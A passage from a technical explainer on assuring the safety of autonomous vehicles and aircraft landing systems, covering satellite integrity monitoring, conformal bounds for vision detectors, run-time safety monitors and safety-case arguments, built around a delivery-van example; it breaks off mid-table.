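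An error bound that correctly reflects poor conditions will sometimes be too large for the measurement to be used. Coordinates' *GNSS SBAS constellation specific monthly analysis summary April 2026* (2026) describes one day that month when disturbed conditions raised the horizontal protection levels of India's augmentation system from their usual 10 to 30 metres to nearly 75 metres. That exceeds the 40-metre limit, so an aircraft would have needed another way to land.

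The survey *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026) applies the same scheme to road vehicles, but the grocery van would need much tighter limits on alert time and error. At 30 km/h it travels 50 metres in the six seconds that a landing aircraft's system may take to raise an alert. If it has half a metre to spare beside a kerb, a multiplier of 5.33 requires a σ of no more than 9 centimetres.

### Leaving out one satellite at a time

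A receiver can also check for faulty satellites itself, using a method from the late 1980s called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). RAIM needs spare measurements. A receiver using one constellation, such as GPS, needs four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and its clock error. With a fifth it can detect a fault, and with a sixth it can usually identify which satellite to exclude.

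*Advanced RAIM* introduces the idea with two measurements of a single coordinate, each with a standard deviation (σ) of 1 metre. One is 0 metres and the other is 10, so the best estimate is 5. But the difference divided by √2 should follow a standard normal distribution, and here it is about 7. Chance alone would produce a value that large less than once in 100 billion pairs of readings, so at least one measurement is faulty, but there is no way to tell which.

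The version for aircraft goes as follows:

1. The receiver calculates its position from all the satellites in view.
2. For each fault that it guards against, it calculates the position again without the satellites that the fault would affect.
3. It compares each of these positions with the first. A difference above a threshold means that something is wrong. Engineers set the thresholds from the rate of false alarms they can accept.
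4. If a comparison fails, the receiver looks for a smaller set of satellites that passes all its own comparisons, and excludes the rest.
5. It calculates a protection level for the set it has kept.

The last step has to allow for faults too small to trip a threshold. Write σ₀ for the standard deviation of the full position, and let fault k have probability p_k, threshold T_k and a standard deviation σ_k for the position without the affected satellites. If Q(u) is the chance that a standard bell-curve value exceeds u, the protection level PL is the solution of

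2Q(PL/σ₀) + Σ p_k Q((PL − T_k)/σ_k) = allowed risk

The first term covers ordinary noise. Each other term covers a fault that has shifted the position by up to T_k from the fault-free position without triggering an alarm.

Suppose the receiver from the earlier example has ten satellites in view, each with a one in 100,000 chance of being faulty. Leaving any one out raises σ from 1.5 to 2 metres, and the threshold is 6.7 metres. Half of LPV-200's risk budget covers noise, and the other half is divided among the ten possible faults. This allows the bound to fail once in 1,000 times when a fault is present, which corresponds to 3.09 standard deviations. The protection level becomes 6.7 + 3.09 × 2, or about 13 metres instead of 8.

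This calculation depends heavily on the low fault rate, which also lets the receiver ignore pairs of independent faults, since they would use only about 2 per cent of the budget. But a single cause can affect many satellites in a constellation, and in the worst case their errors are all consistent with the same wrong position. They then pass every comparison, as the frozen vanes on the Airbus did. The Russian constellation, GLONASS, has had two faults that affected several satellites at once. Receivers can guard against this by using more than one constellation.

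### Who watches the satellites

The fault rates come from years of observation. *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)*, another textbook chapter, describes how WAAS observes GPS from 38 reference stations, each with three receivers at precisely surveyed positions. It reports five GPS clock and orbit faults since 2008, the worst with an error of over 400 metres. When faults occurred in view of WAAS, it corrected the smaller errors and warned users about the larger ones. The WAAS designers treat even their own orbit-estimating software as untrusted, despite its excellent record, because it is too complex to analyse exhaustively for possible failures, and they use much simpler software to set the error bounds.

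GPS also has published performance standards, and outsiders can check whether it meets them. The FAA's *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Analysis Report* (2025) gives the worst satellite's typical (root-mean-square) range error as 2.12 metres, against a limit of 6 metres.

A forged correction message can make the error bound unreliable, because the receiver calculates the bound from figures in these messages. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* warns that an attacker could cause position errors of up to 32 kilometres while setting those figures low to keep the bound, or protection level, small.

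The provider does not monitor the street where the van is driving, either. Aircraft receivers mostly have a clear view of the sky, but the van receives signals that have bounced off nearby buildings, and no reference station can detect those reflections. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) combines satellite data with motion sensors for such streets, and separates whether a bound is valid from whether it is small enough to be useful. A 20-metre bound may be valid but useless to a vehicle that has to stay in its lane.

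### Runway corners in place of satellites

An aircraft can work out its position from where the corners of a runway appear in a camera image, because the corners' coordinates are known. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to find the four corners and estimate a standard deviation for each. They used 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation, all from LARD, a public dataset of runway images.

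A solver finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from there. If the mismatch is large compared with the standard deviations, the system rejects the whole set. In one failure, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The team imposed the same error on all the validation images, and the resulting mismatches were clearly separate from the normal ones.

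That gross error is easy to detect because no aircraft position could make a runway look 184 metres shorter. An error that shifts all the corners together can make them fit a wrong position perfectly, in which case the check does not detect it. Valentin and colleagues also warn that the network's standard deviations are dependable only for the kinds of image it handles well. Even on the validation images, the standard deviations were slightly too small, and the team suggests raising them by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. Larger standard deviations make the bound safer but also let larger faults pass the check.

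A follow-up paper, *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin et al., 2026), derives the protection levels and tests them in simulation. Four corners give eight pixel coordinates for six unknowns, which leaves only two spare coordinates for checking the others. One kilometre from the runway, the bound on the distance along the approach was over 400 metres with four corners and under 26 metres with 30 reference points. Taking the aircraft's orientation from other instruments also tightened the bounds. With four corners at two kilometres, they were then about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres vertically, but still nearly 140 metres along the approach. These bounds are for an integrity risk of 10⁻⁵, which is 50 times what LPV-200 permits.

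They also rest on a guess by Bruvik and colleagues that the network gets each corner badly wrong once in 10,000 times, independently of the others. The researchers say that nobody has records to support this figure, as GPS's operators do for theirs. With only four corners, the method cannot guard against two bad ones at once. This hardly matters at the assumed rate, but if the true rate were one in 100, two or more corners would be wrong in about one image in 1,700, which is nearly 60 times the total risk budget.

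A runway is also an easy scene. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) found uncertainty estimates much better calibrated for runway landing than in its other tests, and attributes this to the limited variety of angles and appearances and to the rarity of hidden points. On a town street, angles and appearances vary widely and points are often hidden.

Lidar researchers have also produced protection levels. *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry with On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level* (2026) reports tests in which its bounds and those of a rival method, PALoc, always covered the true error, and its own bounds were tighter. On another run, over a lawn, PALoc's bound failed to cover the error when the robot returned to its starting point. These comparisons are useful, but showing with 95 per cent confidence that a bound fails less than once in ten million readings takes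 about 30 million independent readings without a failure. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), on positioning in road tunnels, rightly treats its own figure as only a candidate bound until there is evidence of how often the bound holds, how often the system wrongly reports that it is safe, and how quickly it raises an alert.

### Bounds that do not assume a bell curve

Conformal prediction sets the error margin directly from a detector's past errors. Engineers run the finished detector on labelled images it has not seen and sort its errors by size. With 99 errors and a target of 90 per cent, they take the 90th smallest as the margin for every new prediction. If the new images come from the same conditions as the labelled ones, the margin will, on average, be wide enough at least 90 per cent of the time, whatever the shape of the error distribution.

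In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) used conformal prediction to widen the box that a detector draws around a runway. Later software searches inside the box for the runway's corners, so a box that cuts one off can ruin the position estimate. The team aimed for 70 per cent of boxes to contain the whole runway, and divided the permitted 30 per cent of failures equally among the box's four sides. On LARD images, 74 to 77 per cent of the widened boxes contained the runway, and the widening added about 7 to 12 pixels per side.

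The original detectors had mAP scores of 97 and 98. When Zouzou and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if the box also contained the whole runway, those scores fell to about 1. Widening the boxes raised the scores to between 53 and 57.

A target of 70 per cent is far below what a limit of one failure in ten million requires. The method needs at least about ten million calibration examples to give a finite margin at that failure rate, or 40 million if it splits the risk among four sides. The LARD test set has 2,315 images. The multiplier of 5.33 reaches one in ten million with far less data, but only by assuming how rare the largest errors are, and nobody has observed a neural network long enough to check that assumption.

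The conformal guarantee is also an average. If one image in nine is taken at night, a margin could hold for 95 per cent of daytime images and only 50 per cent of night images and still meet a 90 per cent target. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) addresses a similar problem across object types by calculating separate margins for each type.

### Objects with no error bar

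Every method so far puts a bound around something the system has detected, so a pedestrian whom the detector misses gets no bound. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) points out in its review of the field that many conformal guarantees for object detection leave out missed objects.

One remedy is to bound the share of objects missed. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) does this by first calibrating the confidence threshold above which the detector reports an object, then the margins around the boxes. Taylor and colleagues applied the first step to a standard camera detector, separately for each weather condition, and allowed it to miss 20 per cent of objects on average.

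On DAWN, a dataset of about 1,000 traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, the separate thresholds kept misses at about 19 per cent, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. A single threshold for all conditions missed 25 per cent in fog. On the larger BDD100K driving dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night. Recalibrating for night brought misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, too many for a vehicle to brake for each one.

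The separate thresholds also work only if the vehicle knows what weather it is in, and the team's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog. An aircraft using satellite navigation gets the equivalent warning from a network of external stations, but the van has no such network.

The van's rule for a clear road avoids part of this problem, because engineers can bound the error in each lidar echo's measured distance from the road. If σ is 2 centimetres, a multiplier of 5.33 gives a bound of about 11 centimetres. But the van would still hit the half-raised tail-lift even if every echo were accurate to within that bound.

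## Choosing which parts of the system must be trusted

In the tail-lift example, the software's mistake is to conclude from the road's echoes that the way ahead is clear. Whichever part of the van determines whether the way is clear belongs to the trusted base, and the builder needs evidence that it does so correctly.

The driving software as a whole is a poor choice for the trusted part of the system because it is large, it changes with every update, and much of it consists of neural networks. Even ordinary software takes a lot of work to prove correct. *Certified Control* cites the operating-system kernel seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code and took 25 to 30 person-years to verify. Builders therefore add a monitor, a simpler and better-assured component that checks the driving software and can override it. Engineers call this run-time assurance.

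Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. A high-performance controller runs the machine, with a simple, carefully verified controller as backup. Engineers work out the states from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe, and the system switches to that controller when the machine reaches the edge of this region. The Boeing 777 similarly has a secondary controller that uses the control laws of the older 747. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, 2023) describes another aircraft design, in which the monitor predicts the aircraft's future state and switches to deterministic guidance if the aircraft would break its clearance limits.

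Simplex suits machines whose controller is the hardest part to get right, but in a self-driving car, perception is harder. If the monitor uses the planner's world model, it will miss the same pedestrians as the planner. Perception, including its neural networks, then stays in the trusted base. So the builder has to decide which world model the monitor will use.

### Planners that may fail in any way

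*Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Wagner and colleagues, 2021), a Carnegie Mellon University patent that dates back to a 2016 application, divides driving software into "doers" and "checkers". A doer plans a path or turns it into speed and steering commands. A checker, or safety gate, either passes on the doer's output or blocks it. Safety depends on the checkers, so the doers may fail in any way, even maliciously.

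This works because checking a path is much simpler than planning one. A planner searches an enormous number of possible paths, while the gate checks only one. It steps along that path on an occupancy grid (a map of squares marked free or occupied) and rejects it if any step touches an occupied square.

A moving car still needs instructions after a gate has blocked its path, so another doer and checker keep an emergency plan ready. The data take this route:

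1. Perception turns the sensor data into an occupancy grid.
2. The primary planner proposes a path, and a "safing" planner proposes an emergency path that ends in a stop, if possible at the roadside.
3. A gate checks each path against the grid. The primary path must also stay within limits that keep the emergency path achievable.
4. A later stage turns the paths into speed and steering commands, with its own doers and gates.
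5. A selector sends the primary commands to the vehicle if they are available, and the emergency commands otherwise. If it receives neither, it hits the brakes and cuts the throttle.

The emergency path has to end with the vehicle stopped, because a car that swerves round a fallen tree and drives on at full speed may hit a boulder that was out of sensor range when the swerve began.

The patent reports how a simulated vehicle behaves in normal operation and in eight kinds of failure, in which a planner, a command generator or a gate malfunctions or crashes. The vehicle stops safely in all eight, but in two of them it makes an emergency stop that the patent describes as avoidable.

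The design takes planning out of the trusted base but leaves perception in it. None of the eight failures is in perception. All the planning gates use the same grid, and the patent assumes that the world model contains enough information to represent every obstacle. If the tail-lift is missing from the grid, both planners and both gates will treat the path as clear.

To remove perception from the trusted parts as well, the builder has to give the gates separate sensing, assured to the level that braking needs. The patent describes a modest example, an optional extra channel for test sites in which equipment such as a radio beacon reports where the staff are, and the vehicle stops if one of them gets too close. Pedestrians don't carry beacons, so on a public road the gates would need an obstacle detector that can be assured.

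### A lidar detector that engineers can analyse

Synergistic Redundancy partly achieves this. Aniculaesei describes it as separating a mission layer, which does all the driving, from a safety layer that guards against missed obstacles. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents a later version. It examines four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, including the one in Tempe. In each, the software had failed to detect an obstacle or had ignored it after detecting it. The design therefore guards against only one fault, a real obstacle missing from the main system's list.

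That makes the detector's task much smaller. To avoid hitting an obstacle, a car needs the obstacle's distance, with a strict limit on any overestimate, and a line on the road that it must not cross. The detector doesn't have to identify the obstacle.

The safety layer detects obstacles using lidar and Depth Clustering, an older geometric algorithm with no neural network. The lidar's lasers sit in a vertical column, so each direction gives a column of points that starts on the road near the car. The algorithm calculates the slope from each point to the next, moving up the column. On a flat road the slope stays near zero. Where it changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm treats the points from there upwards as an obstacle. The safety layer then compares its obstacles with the main system's list. If the list is missing an obstacle that the car could hit within the time it needs to stop,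 the safety layer brakes.

Since this is plain geometry, Bansal and colleagues could work out which obstacles the algorithm is certain to detect. They simplified the answer to a straight line,

y ≥ kx + b

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and k and b depend on the lidar and its settings. Once a regulator has set the lowest obstacle that a car must avoid, the line gives the distance at which detection is certain. The usual stopping-distance formula, solved for speed, then gives the highest safe speed,

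v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the braking, L is the computing delay and D is the distance available for stopping.

For a simulated car and an obstacle 75 centimetres high, the limit was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). That speed corresponds to a D of about 21 metres, although the lidar has a range of 100 metres. The lidar may detect such an obstacle from beyond D, but the guarantee doesn't depend on that.

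The calculation assumes a delay of 0.01 seconds, but the team's own timings add up to a worst case of 0.048 seconds, excluding time spent waiting for data. The longer delay lowers the limit only to 17.4 m/s, so it hardly matters here, but an assessor should check figures like this.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from a public dataset recorded by Waymo's cars. Of the labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a risk of collision, and an automatic count showed that the algorithm detected 7,402 of them. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split in two, which left no real misses. Even if all 7,565 detections had been independent, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the miss rate is below about one in 2,500. Many were of the same vehicles in successive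 frames, so the evidence is weaker than that.

The team also ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle from various starting distances and speeds. In a third of them, they made the main system miss the vehicle. When the car started below the speed limit, these runs ended the same way as runs in which it braked from the start. When it started above the limit, it crashed more often than it did when braking from the start.

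The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car. It requires every laser beam that hits something solid to return an echo, but very dark, transparent or mirror-like surfaces may not return one. It excludes deliberate attacks on the lidar. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. Later steps, which group the points and filter out false detections, could in principle discard a real obstacle.

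Fog is a bigger problem. The paper's rule of thumb is that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The simulated lidar would reach only one metre in dense fog, but its lowest beam meets the road 3.9 metres away, so the guarantee would no longer hold at all. The car would need a way to detect fog, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other work.

The tail-lift could also go undetected. The analysis covers obstacles that hang above the road only if at least one beam hits them. The simulated lidar has 32 lasers spread over about 41 degrees. If they are evenly spaced, the beams are 23 centimetres apart at 10 metres, and a steel plate seen edge-on could fit between them.

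*Perception Simplex* can only respond by braking to a stop. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) write in *Synergistic Simplex* that it can substantially degrade a car's performance even when the main system has made no mistake. In their successor, when the safety layer rejects an action, it first sends the main system the limit that the action broke and requests another action. If the new action passes the same check, the car carries on. Otherwise, the safety layer takes over. This seems a clear improvement, since every action is still checked before it goes ahead.

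Their other change, which is more debatable, lets the safety layer use lane positions from the main system's neural network. Safety designs traditionally forbid this. The paper sets out conditions for it and starts with functions that it calls independent, meaning that no data flow between them. But that definition doesn't rule out a common-cause failure. In the paper's example, the lane detector and the obstacle detector use the same sensor data. If both rely on a camera, low sun could hide an obstacle from the obstacle detector and make the lane detector misplace the lane, so that the safety layer wrongly treats the obstacle as outside the car's path.

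### Evidence that is cheap to check

In *Certified Control*, the main software sends the monitor a certificate containing its proposed action, the signed sensor readings it has chosen as evidence and, where needed, a statement of what those readings show. The monitor only checks this evidence and does no perception of its own, so the main software can use any method to find it.

Falling snow shows why this helps. Snowflakes return laser echoes, so a monitor that worked on raw lidar data would need a complicated filter to tell them from obstacles. Here the main software does the filtering and submits only the points that remain. The monitor checks that:

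- every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance
- the points span the lane from side to side and from bottom to top
- no gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set width or height.

Each echo shows that the laser had a clear line to the point that reflected it. If all the gaps between these points are small, no obstacle wider and taller than a gap can be within the stopping distance. If the filter removes a real obstacle by mistake, it leaves a hole in the points and the monitor rejects the certificate, so the filter can be wrong without making the car unsafe.

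A check like this could catch the tail-lift. Suppose the van's lidar is 2.2 metres above the road, and the steel plate is 10 metres ahead and 1.3 metres up. The plate's shadow on the road begins about 23 metres away, beyond the 15 metres that the van's existing rule covers. But a beam that reaches the road 30 metres away is about 1.5 metres up at the 10-metre mark, so its echo is evidence about the space at windscreen height. If the plate is 5 centimetres thick and 1.5 metres deep, it blocks a band of such beams about 17 centimetres high. If the largest permitted gap is 15 centimetres, the main software could not assemble a valid certificate. The van would need a denser lidar than the one in the *Perception Simplex* simulation, whose beams are too far apart to meet that limit even on an empty road.

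The team tested the lidar certificate on a one-tenth-scale model car, using paper confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates when there was enough space ahead. When the team made the main software wrongly filter out plastic cables, which represented fallen branches, the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor, which the team proved correct by hand, had 32 lines of code, while the software that produced the certificates had 2,162. The experiment left out the signatures, but timing tests suggest that signing is fast enough to be practical, since one scheme signed and verified 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds.

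The monitor can't tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it doesn't detect long, thin obstacles. It also relies on the certificate for the position of the lane, so if the main software submits the wrong lane, the monitor can correctly confirm that that lane is empty. The published certificate also includes the largest permitted gaps, but a production monitor should store these itself so that the main software can't loosen them.

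A separate certificate covers the lane lines. The main software submits a signed camera image and the lines it has found. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel and a lane's width apart, and then that they match bright markings in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several wrong lane lines, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. But the monitor also failed when the paint was faded or cars queuing at a traffic light hid the lines.

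Sunlight reflected along a concrete barrier can look like a lane line, and the paper links this to Teslas that have swerved towards barriers. The team therefore added lidar points to show that each line lies on the road. In a test with the model car, they raised one strip of tape on a platform so that it looked like a normal lane line to the camera, and the combined check rejected it. However, adding lidar brought back complexity, because the monitor needs the ground's position and the software that estimates it is too complicated to verify easily. That software therefore belongs to the trusted base.

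Certificates must also be fresh. In one version, the monitor rejects images more than 0.8 seconds old and stops the car if no certificate arrives for that long. At 30 km/h, the van would travel 6.7 metres in that time, two-thirds of its 10-metre stopping distance.

### A world model that predicts its sensors

Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems*, want the monitor to use the main system's world model or a close copy of it. They argue that a separate model built with conventional software will probably be less accurate and cause false alarms, and that if it is accurate enough, the main system could have used it instead. If the separate model is built with machine learning, they argue, that machine learning also needs assurance. They would rather put the effort into keeping one model accurate.

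The design reverses the usual flow of data. The world model predicts what each sensor's software should report next, and that software returns only the difference between the prediction and the actual reading, called the prediction error. A small error leads to a small correction. A large error is called a "surprise", and a slower reasoning layer looks for its cause. That layer may ignore a sensor for a few frames, rebuild the model, or move the car, for example into the shade of a lorry when the sun is dazzling the cameras.

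In the Tempe crash, this design would have kept the record of Elaine Herzberg's movement each time her label changed, and treated the new label as a discrepancy to resolve. The design can also react to an obstacle that no detector recognises. For example, if an overturned lorry hides vehicles that the model predicts, their disappearance causes a surprise.

But a consistent blind spot causes no surprise. Jha and colleagues give the example of a system that can't detect red cars. Its model contains no red cars, so it predicts none, and the sensors' reports match that prediction until the system hits one. They propose a few million miles of simulated driving to find such faults. This test is sensible, but it can only reveal blindness to things the simulator contains. If nobody has put a half-raised tail-lift in the simulator, the van could pass the test even if it can't detect one.

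They also claim that the reasoning layer can only make the model more cautious. This is true when the layer adds a "ghost" vehicle behind a lorry that blocks the view. But in another of their examples, a camera detects a bicycle on a motorway, and the layer infers that it must be a picture on the back of a van because bicycles aren't allowed there. If someone is cycling there illegally, the same reasoning would record the cyclist as a van, and the planner might predict that it will move much faster than it does. The reasoning layer therefore belongs in the trusted base, along with the sensors, the software that interprets them and the software that maintains the model.

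Jha and colleagues describe their paper as purely conceptual, so there are no test results to set against those of the other designs.

| Design | What must be trusted | Errors that escape | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doer/checker, as patented | Perception, the gates, the selector, the emergency stop | Any obstacle missing from the shared grid | Avoidable emergency stops in two of eight simulated failures |
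| *Perception Simplex* | The lidar, its geometric detector, the estimate of its range, the brakes | Low obstacles, surfaces that return no echo, any mistake other than a missed obstacle | Some extra braking in simulation; no overall rate |
| *Certified Control*, lidar version | The lidar and its signatures, the monitor, low-level control, the brakes | Obstacles thinner than the permitted gap, an empty but wrong lane | Whenever the main software fails to assemble the evidence; no overall rate |
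| Model-centred design | The sensors and their software, the world model, the reasoning layer, the monitor | Blind spots that the model and the sensors share | Untested |

The last column has the weakest evidence, because none of these designs comes with a measured rate of needless braking on real roads.

### Too simple to drive with

*Certified Control* also makes the best-known case against simple monitors. A monitor should be verifiable, "tolerant" (it intervenes only when it has to) and "sensitive" (it prevents crashes in a wide range of normal conditions). The paper argues that a monitor with its own perception can have only two of these properties. In snow, a monitor that brakes only when a tenth of the laser points are close may miss a motorcycle, which blocks fewer points than that. If the threshold is much lower, the monitor will brake for snowflakes. Software that can tell a motorcycle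 from snowflakes is hard to verify.

A crude monitor can also cause harm directly. In an example from Jha and colleagues, the main system moves over to give a cyclist room, and a simple lane-keeping monitor steers the car back towards the cyclist.

*Perception Simplex* avoids part of this problem by giving the monitor less to do. Its safety layer doesn't steer or classify anything, and a speed limit makes up for its short guaranteed range. As a result, the vehicle drives more slowly and sometimes brakes unnecessarily. *Certified Control* keeps the monitor simple by leaving the difficult perception to the main software, but a bug there that invalidates the certificate can stop a car that was in no danger. Jha and colleagues accept crude, independent monitors for last-second emergency braking and for checking that the vehicle is still within its operational design domain. For everything else,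 they prefer a monitor with a full world model.

The objection matters more at higher speeds. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and braking at 7.5 m/s² needs 60 metres to stop. That is nearly three times the distance at which the simulated lidar is certain to detect a 75-centimetre obstacle, so such a crude monitor could not protect the car. The grocery van needs only about 10 metres at 30 km/h, so a simple lidar monitor is a realistic choice for it in clear weather. Its builder would still have to measure how often the van brakes unnecessarily.

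### When one network goes from sensors to path

All of these designs are meant for a main system with recognisable parts, such as an object detector and a planner. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe a shift towards end-to-end systems, in which a neural network maps raw sensor data directly to driving actions. Their examples include recent versions of Tesla's FSD, and they think the approach is becoming a dominant commercial strategy.

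An end-to-end network may have no object list to inspect, so there is no clear boundary between perception and planning. A doer/checker gate can check the path or commands that the network outputs, but it needs an occupancy grid from another source. *Perception Simplex* normally compares the network's object list with its own. Without the network's list, its safety layer could not determine whether the network had missed an obstacle or was about to steer round it, and would have only the path to check.

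*Certified Control* assumes that designers can justify the main controller with a logical argument, but notes that this may not be possible with end-to-end learning. A separate program might solve this by gathering evidence for the path the network chose. That program wouldn't need to be trusted either, since the monitor would check its evidence. Model-centred assurance would require a separate world model in ordinary terms such as "pedestrian" and "lane", because nobody can check a rule about pedestrians against a network's internal numbers.

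Researchers have proposed several guards for such networks that differ in where they get their information. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) adds five traffic-safety rules to a finished network without retraining it. Each rule sets one limit on throttle, brake or steering. The rules for following distance come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and those for bends from a simple model of how a car corners. The guard is easy to add because it works with any network that exposes its "scene signals", but those signals are the network's own description of the surroundings. If the network hasn't detected a pedestrian, the guard won't limit the throttle for that pedestrian. The guard can therefore correct bad driving decisions, but perception stays in the trusted base.

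*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes two other external safety layers. SafetyNet changes the network's path if the car couldn't physically follow it, or if it breaks a traffic rule or is likely to lead to a collision. FusionAssurance calculates a new path that stays close to the network's but keeps away from obstacles. The paper's own system adds a slower reasoning layer, which combines a conventional planner with a knowledge graph (a store of facts and the relations between them). The system doesn't use vision-language models here because they can be slow and can invent things. An assessor would need to find out which detector finds the obstacles for each layer, and whether that detector shares sensors or software with the network.

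Designers of larger systems must also choose which parts to trust. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Simplex arrangement around controllers that use foundation models (large, general-purpose neural networks) for perception or planning. The learned part keeps control only while the monitor's checks justify its operation. Otherwise, a verified controller takes over. In one drone system the paper cites, neural perception produces a symbolic description of the landing site, which software uses to assess safety before the drone lands. If the description omits a power line, the safety assessment will not account for it.

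In the supervised systems that carmakers sell today, the independent check is largely the driver, whose role Nebot and Berrio Perez describe as shifting to safety oversight. Drivers see the road with their own eyes, so their sensing is separate from the system's. But people's attention fades when they watch a system and rarely have to intervene, and a warning may come too late or not at all, as in the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

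The grocery van's remote operator has no sensors separate from the van's. If the builder switched to an end-to-end network that relied on the van's cameras, a lidar monitor would be the only check with a separate view of the road. The monitor would have to test every path against the obstacles it had detected before the van followed that path.

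## Writing the safety argument

Safety engineers must explain in writing why the lidar monitor makes the grocery van safe enough. One branch of that argument starts from the claim that sensing errors do not cause the van to hit a pedestrian. They usually draw such an argument as a tree, with this claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the safety consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for such trees, covering autonomous systems with machine-learnt parts. In these templates, an argument is the reasoning that links evidence to a claim, and an assumption is a claim made without support. The templates also include "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a recording in which the lidar missed a person. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support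 for the claim, for example because nobody in the tests wore dark clothing. The builder should write the strongest defeater beside each claim, since a good assessor will think of it.

### What counts as a sensing error

The top claim is too vague to test. "Does not hit" can't mean "never hits", so the builder needs to specify a maximum collision rate. SIL 3 allows at most one collision in ten million hours. "Pedestrian" has to include toddlers, wheelchair users and people lying in the road.

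The phrase "because of a sensing error" is the most open to abuse. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked lorry and the van hits them. The sensor team could say that no lidar can see through a lorry and assign the collision to the planning team, who could reply that the planner had no information about the child. A stricter definition settles the dispute by attributing a collision to a sensing error if the van would have avoided it with a correct world model. A correct model would have included the child, so this collision counts as one caused by a sensing error.

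The builder then has to limit the van's speed beside anything that could hide a person. If a child could appear 5 metres ahead, a van that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in time only if it is travelling below about 19 km/h.

The strongest defeater here is the choice of rate. A town might reject a robot that hits people as often as human drivers do, or might accept it if it replaced worse drivers. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) lists perceived risk, ethics and trade-offs between risks as reasons why "sufficiently safe" is hard to define. Its method starts from an accepted definition, so the builder has to get one elsewhere.

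### Inside and outside the operating domain

SACE, a method from the University of York, has eight stages. Version 1.1, dated 27 July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage. SACE's top-level pattern divides the safety claim into two parts, one for operation inside the defined operating context and one for operation outside it, including unplanned excursions.

For the van, the operational design domain could be mapped streets in one town, in daylight, on dry roads, at up to 30 km/h. The inside half of the argument then needs three claims:

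- When the lidar check passes, no pedestrian is in the van's path for the next 15 metres.
- When the check fails, the van stops before it leaves the stretch that it last found clear.
- Near anything that could hide a person, the van is slow enough to stop.

The outside half needs a claim that the van recognises when it has left the domain and responds safely.

Hawkins and colleagues also mark points in the tree where the author must argue for confidence in an item that the rest depends on, such as the description of the operating context or the list of hazardous scenarios. "Dry roads" would be hard to defend as a description of the operating context, because a street-cleaning lorry can soak a road on a cloudless day when the forecast is dry. The van needs enough grip to brake at 6 m/s², so the domain should be defined by grip, and the builder then has to explain how the van determines that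 it has enough.

### An assumption for every input

The inventory of inputs now becomes a list of assumptions. For this one claim, it might look like this:

| Input | What the argument assumes | What could defeat the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | An echo from the road means that nothing stood between the van and that spot | A mirror, or false pulses from an attacker |
| Wheel speed | The tyres grip, so the reading is close to the speed over the ground | Ice, spilt diesel |
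| Satellite positioning and map | The van is on an approved street | Reflected signals that place it one street away |
| Cameras | The van never takes a red light for a green one | Low sun behind the signal |
| Radar, messages from other vehicles | Nothing, because they can only add obstacles | A software change that lets them remove one |
| Remote operator | Nothing, because the operator cannot overrule a failed check | An override added later to free stranded vans |
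| Cargo thermometer | Nothing, because it cannot affect motion | A shared wire or processor |

An input that can only make the van brake needs no assurance for this claim. Its false alarms belong in a separate branch of the safety argument, which covers needless braking and the risk it creates for drivers behind.

The lidar decides whether the path is clear, but that isn't enough to class the cameras as low-integrity inputs, because a van that mistakes a red light for green could reach a crossing at full speed just as people step off the kerb. The builder can either produce evidence about traffic-light recognition or have the van slow down at every crossing in case somebody steps out. Slowing down delays deliveries but makes the safety argument much shorter.

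Researchers seldom write down assumptions of this kind. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and run-time assurance of systems that combine software with physical machinery. They extracted 321 guarantees and the 423 assumptions behind them, and gave each assumption one or more subject labels, 637 in total.

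| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
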